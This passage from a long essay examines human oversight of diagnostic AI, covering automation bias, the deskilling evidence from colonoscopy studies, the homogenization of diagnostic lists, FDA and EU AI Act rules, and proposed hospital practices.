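All these tests treat following a wrong output as a failure. Yet several models have outscored the doctors who used them, so those doctors would have done better by copying the models' answers. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out the irony that the people whose mistakes an AI is supposed to avoid end up overseeing it. Still, a reviewer who always agrees adds no check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that if a persuasive explanation leads people who rate AI output to always defer, the benefit of having them may disappear.

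Signal detection theory shows when each side is right. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with an error rate $e$ of 5%, and a reviewer reverses any answer she thinks is wrong. She improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which means

$$H e > F (1 - e).$$

If an AI answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors but wrongly reverses 20% of its correct answers will fix 4 answers and spoil 19. Accuracy falls to 80%, so she would do better to accept every answer.

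But she would do slightly better still with a stricter threshold. If missing an error is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, her best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-e}{k\,e}.$$

When both mistakes are equally bad, $c^*$ is 1.75. She then catches only 18% of the errors but reverses just 0.5% of the correct answers, and accuracy rises to about 95.5%. She agrees with the AI almost 99% of the time, so only an audit could tell her apart from someone who approves everything.

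If missing an error is 50 times as bad as flagging a correct answer, the same reviewer should flag 92% of the errors and 40% of the correct answers. This is reasonable when a flag leads to a scan or a second opinion, which does much less harm than a missed dissection. A high rate of agreement with the AI can therefore be negligent when the reviewer could easily order a test, even though the same rate can be right when her only option is to overrule the AI.

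Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people and they can't check its work. They distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence against it, from *strong* automation bias, in which she has seen such evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence, but they mainly criticize the strong form, because the person gives up a judgment she had a duty to make.

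Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes made by the pathologists in Rosbach's study as strong automation bias. But the pathologists may have been unsure of their own estimates and had good reason to trust the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust should match how well the system actually performs, however confident the person feels. This reply relies on hindsight. The 29 helpful changes may have come from weighing the AI's advice in the same way, and a pathologist can't keep those and avoid the 38 harmful ones unless she can tell them apart at the time.

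Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. The AI rates the applicant as high risk, and he knows that its data included too few people with irregular incomes. He defers anyway because the AI is usually right. He has a specific reason to doubt this rating, and Lange would also have him stop following the AI when he has such a reason.

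There is some evidence that people defer to an AI when they wouldn't defer to a person. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players of a trust game judged how likely a partner was to cooperate and then received advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same kind of advice from an expert had no significant effect. This result counts against the view of Zwaan and her colleagues that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, although a trust game is very different from diagnosis.

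An organisation can have people review only the cases where the AI is least confident. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the fact-checker scored 60.5%, while the majority vote of several people scored 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

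Part of that last gain may come from practice, since some people who had the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, combined accuracy reached 90.3% when practised people worked without help. Giving them the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that divides work this way should repeat its audit as reviewers gain experience and whenever the AI changes.

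Sending reviewers only the cases the AI is unsure about depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Reviewers will never catch a confident error this way, so they should also check a random sample of the other cases. If an audit shows that their review adds nothing in those cases, the organisation can reasonably accept the outputs without it, but should then stop counting human review as a safeguard for them.

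## Keeping skill, variety and responsibility in routine use

An audit measures what reviewers can do on the day of the test. Most trials of diagnostic AI are just as brief, so they can't show what happens to doctors who receive an AI's list of possible diagnoses for every patient for years. Those doctors might get worse at thinking of diagnoses themselves, or start to miss the same diagnoses as their colleagues.

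### Whether doctors lose the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

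The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison centre without AI, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against blaming AI alone. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier endoscopists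 may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for.

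Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
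| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group became detectably worse, but the results for the experienced endoscopists are compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

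Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If endoscopists pay less attention because they are used to having help, their attention may recover once the help is gone. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over three years.

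All these studies concern detection, not hypothesis generation. An endoscopist has to notice a growth that is in front of her, whereas a doctor who thinks of an aortic dissection has to recall the disease unprompted. Recalling something generally strengthens memory more than seeing it again does. A doctor who often reads "aortic dissection" on a list may therefore get better at recognising the name without getting any better at thinking of it herself. But the list might also teach her about diseases she didn't know. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that medical AI erodes skill and found only the Polish study, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

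#### Trainees

Trainees may never learn the skill. In Harada's trial, interns took more of their diagnoses from the list than experienced doctors did. The 2026 studies of medical students by Hayden and Roemer measured how well students diagnosed with a chatbot's help, which doesn't show how well they could later diagnose without it.

The closest experiment on learning comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students who used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about as well as them on the exam.

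Diagnosis depends more on remembered facts than school mathematics does, so the size of the effect may be different. But the experiment suggests that a teaching hospital should be more cautious with trainees than with qualified staff. The hospital could show a trainee which findings her list of diagnoses doesn't explain and let her try again before she sees the AI's list.

### When everyone consults the same model

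If every doctor in a hospital uses the same model, each doctor's list of possible diagnoses can improve while the lists become more alike. As an invented example, suppose five doctors discuss a case, and without AI each thinks of the right diagnosis 65% of the time, independently of the others. All five then miss it in only about 0.5% of cases (0.35⁵).

Now suppose all five doctors see the same AI list, which includes the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. Each doctor considers the right diagnosis 85% of the time when it is listed and 35% of the time when it isn't. Individually, each does better than before, considering the right diagnosis in 75% of all cases. But all five miss it in 2.3% of cases, more than four times as often as before, because an omission from the list affects them all. The real difference would be smaller, since doctors tend to miss the same hard cases even without AI.

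A patient who sees only one doctor benefits when that doctor has a better list of possible diagnoses, even if other doctors have similar lists. The similarity harms a patient who seeks a second opinion after a missed diagnosis and sees a doctor who has read the same list. Similar lists can also lead all of a hospital's clinics to overlook the same disease, and nobody may notice.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more.

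*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards that offer vague suggestions for getting unstuck. The 36 participants came up with more ideas, in more detail, with ChatGPT than with the cards. But ideas from different participants were also more alike, and participants felt less responsible for them.

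Unlike a story, a diagnosis usually has a right answer, so if two doctors both add the correct disease to their lists, the lists become more alike and also better. Similarity is harmful when doctors share an error or give up a good idea of their own. Harada's trial showed signs of this, because physicians given the AI's list wrote fewer diagnoses of their own even when the right answer wasn't on it. But the trial measured the overlap between physicians' diagnoses and the AI's, which is only indirect evidence that physicians' diagnoses overlapped more with each other's.

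#### Combining independent lists

Combining lists works well when people write them independently. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts doctors' free-text diagnoses into standard terms and merges them. Individual diagnosticians were right on 46% of 1,333 cases, while the combined answers of ten were right on 76%.

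In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because people and models tended to make different errors. The physicians had not seen the models' answers. If they had, they would probably have made more of the same errors, and combining the answers would have helped less.

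Merging lists can also hide an unusual suggestion. Suppose a diagnosis gets one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. If four lists all start with a heart attack and one has a dissection in second place, the heart attack gets 4 points and the dissection gets half a point. A team that reports only the top-scoring diagnosis will leave out the dissection. To consider a wider range of hypotheses, the team should also look at diagnoses that only one person or model suggested.

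### How US rules treat lists and single answers

In the United States, whether a tool shows a list or a single answer can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and published guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

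The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of the September 2022 version. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

| Question | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ranked list of diagnoses qualify as "not a device"? | Yes | Yes |
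| What about one specific diagnosis? | No | No, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| What about a risk score for a disease? | No | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some long-term scores, but will for a prediction about the next 24 hours |
| Can software for urgent decisions qualify? | No, under the third and fourth criteria | No, under the fourth criterion |
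| Where does automation bias come in? | Mainly under the third criterion, with a warning that it may be more likely with a single output than with a list | Under the fourth criterion, with no comparison between single outputs and lists |

In 2022, the FDA reasoned that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that all decision support involves automation, so Congress can't have regarded automation bias as disqualifying. It added that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most likely. The research doesn't settle this disagreement. The radiologists in Spitzer's study repeated more of GPT-4's errors when shown a list than when shown one answer, but GPT-4 also gave different answers in the two formats.

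The current guidance even includes a tool that produces a differential diagnosis. The tool may show several diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA sets no threshold for "highly improbable" and doesn't say who should decide. If the software decides, it will hide the alternatives whenever it rates them very unlikely, even when that rating is wrong. It may also hide a dissection that is improbable but still worth a scan.

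The exclusion of urgent decisions affects the most dangerous cases. The FDA assumes that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that lists causes of sudden chest pain for emergency doctors could therefore be a device, while a similar tool for long-standing stomach pain might not be. When a tool falls outside the definition of a device, the FDA has not reviewed how often its lists include the right answer.

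#### Does a list show that the doctor decided?

Giving the doctor a list of options doesn't show that she considered them. She might accept the first of ten entries in two seconds, or carefully check a single recommendation against the patient's findings. The FDA's fourth criterion can't distinguish these cases, because it concerns what the software is intended to let the doctor do, not what she actually does. A record of what she thought before she saw the list, and of which findings led her to accept or reject its entries, would be better evidence.

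### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals will probably have to inform staff about the requirements for human oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

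Awareness is a weak safeguard on its own, since planted errors misled Qazi's physicians despite their training on AI.

These requirements do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review names medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to most diagnostic software.

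Article 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to introduce specific rules later (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). Under that proposal, according to ICTRecht's *MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act*, the Commission could still include the essence of Article 14 in a technical specification for devices. The 2026 amendment kept AI medical devices in the high-risk category, but Taylor Wessing (2026) expected lawmakers to reconsider an exemption when they revise the device rules.

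#### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requirements like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The requirement then gives false reassurance, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. It also shifts the blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person assigned to catch its errors.

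Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

Doctors may be better placed to oversee an AI than many of the officials Green has in mind, because they can examine the patient and order tests. In some trials, doctors also rejected most of the AI's wrong suggestions. But Green's argument about blame applies equally to hospitals. If a hospital gives a doctor two minutes to read ten possible diagnoses and she misses the correct one, the hospital can point out that it was on her screen. The Canadian emergency physicians who wanted Isabel's list kept out of the patient's record were worried about this kind of blame.

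### Rules for routine use

A hospital's rules for using the tool can help address lost skill, similar lists and misplaced blame. Researchers have tested parts of the rules below, but mostly in short experiments.

#### Regular cases without the AI

Doctors should regularly diagnose some cases without the AI, though this may not be enough to preserve their skill. In the Polish centres, almost half the colonoscopies after the AI arrived were done without it (648 of 1,382), but detection in those colonoscopies still fell. If the AI caused the fall, frequent unaided practice didn't prevent it.

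Unaided cases are still the only way to find out whether skill is declining. A hospital would need about 800 cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%, so it should track whole departments rather than individual doctors. It can use past cases with confirmed diagnoses, so that no current patient goes without help. Doctors should write their own lists of possible diagnoses, because choosing from a set of options would not test whether they can still think of the right one.

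#### A record of first answers

In at least a random sample of cases, the software should ask the doctor for her own possible diagnoses and lock her answer before showing the AI's. This rule has the most evidence because several trials used the same procedure. The trials show that the procedure reveals both helpful and harmful changes of mind, but not that years of writing first answers preserves a doctor's skill or keeps colleagues' lists of diagnoses different from one another.

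The hospital also has to decide who can see these records. If managers use them to discipline doctors, doctors will protect themselves by writing down every disease they can think of. The records will then no longer show which diseases the doctors actually considered.

#### Time to review the list

The hospital should measure how long staff take to review the AI's output and schedule time for it. The extra 35 seconds per consultation in the Madrid trial would add almost 12 minutes over 20 patients. In its examples of software that qualifies, the FDA also expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the recommendations.

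The evidence that time matters is indirect. For example, pathologists gave an AI's estimates more weight under time pressure. A hospital could test the rule by giving some clinics longer appointments and comparing how often doctors catch planted errors in simulated cases. If the hospital can't spare the time, it shouldn't count the doctor's review as a safeguard.

#### Someone who can withdraw the tool

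One named person should have the authority to change the tool or switch it off. She might hide the list for patients with dizziness if it too often leaves out the right diagnosis, or go back to an earlier version if an update makes the lists worse. The hospital should decide in advance which results would require her to act, so that she doesn't have to argue for a change after patients have been harmed. Her budget and promotion should not depend on the tool's success.

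This rule is a sensible answer to Green's criticism because it places responsibility on someone who can change the system, but none of the trials has tested it. The rule also depends on the unaided cases, because the person in charge needs to know how well doctors diagnose without the AI before an emergency forces her to withdraw it. If they have become worse at diagnosing without it, switching it off suddenly could harm patients.
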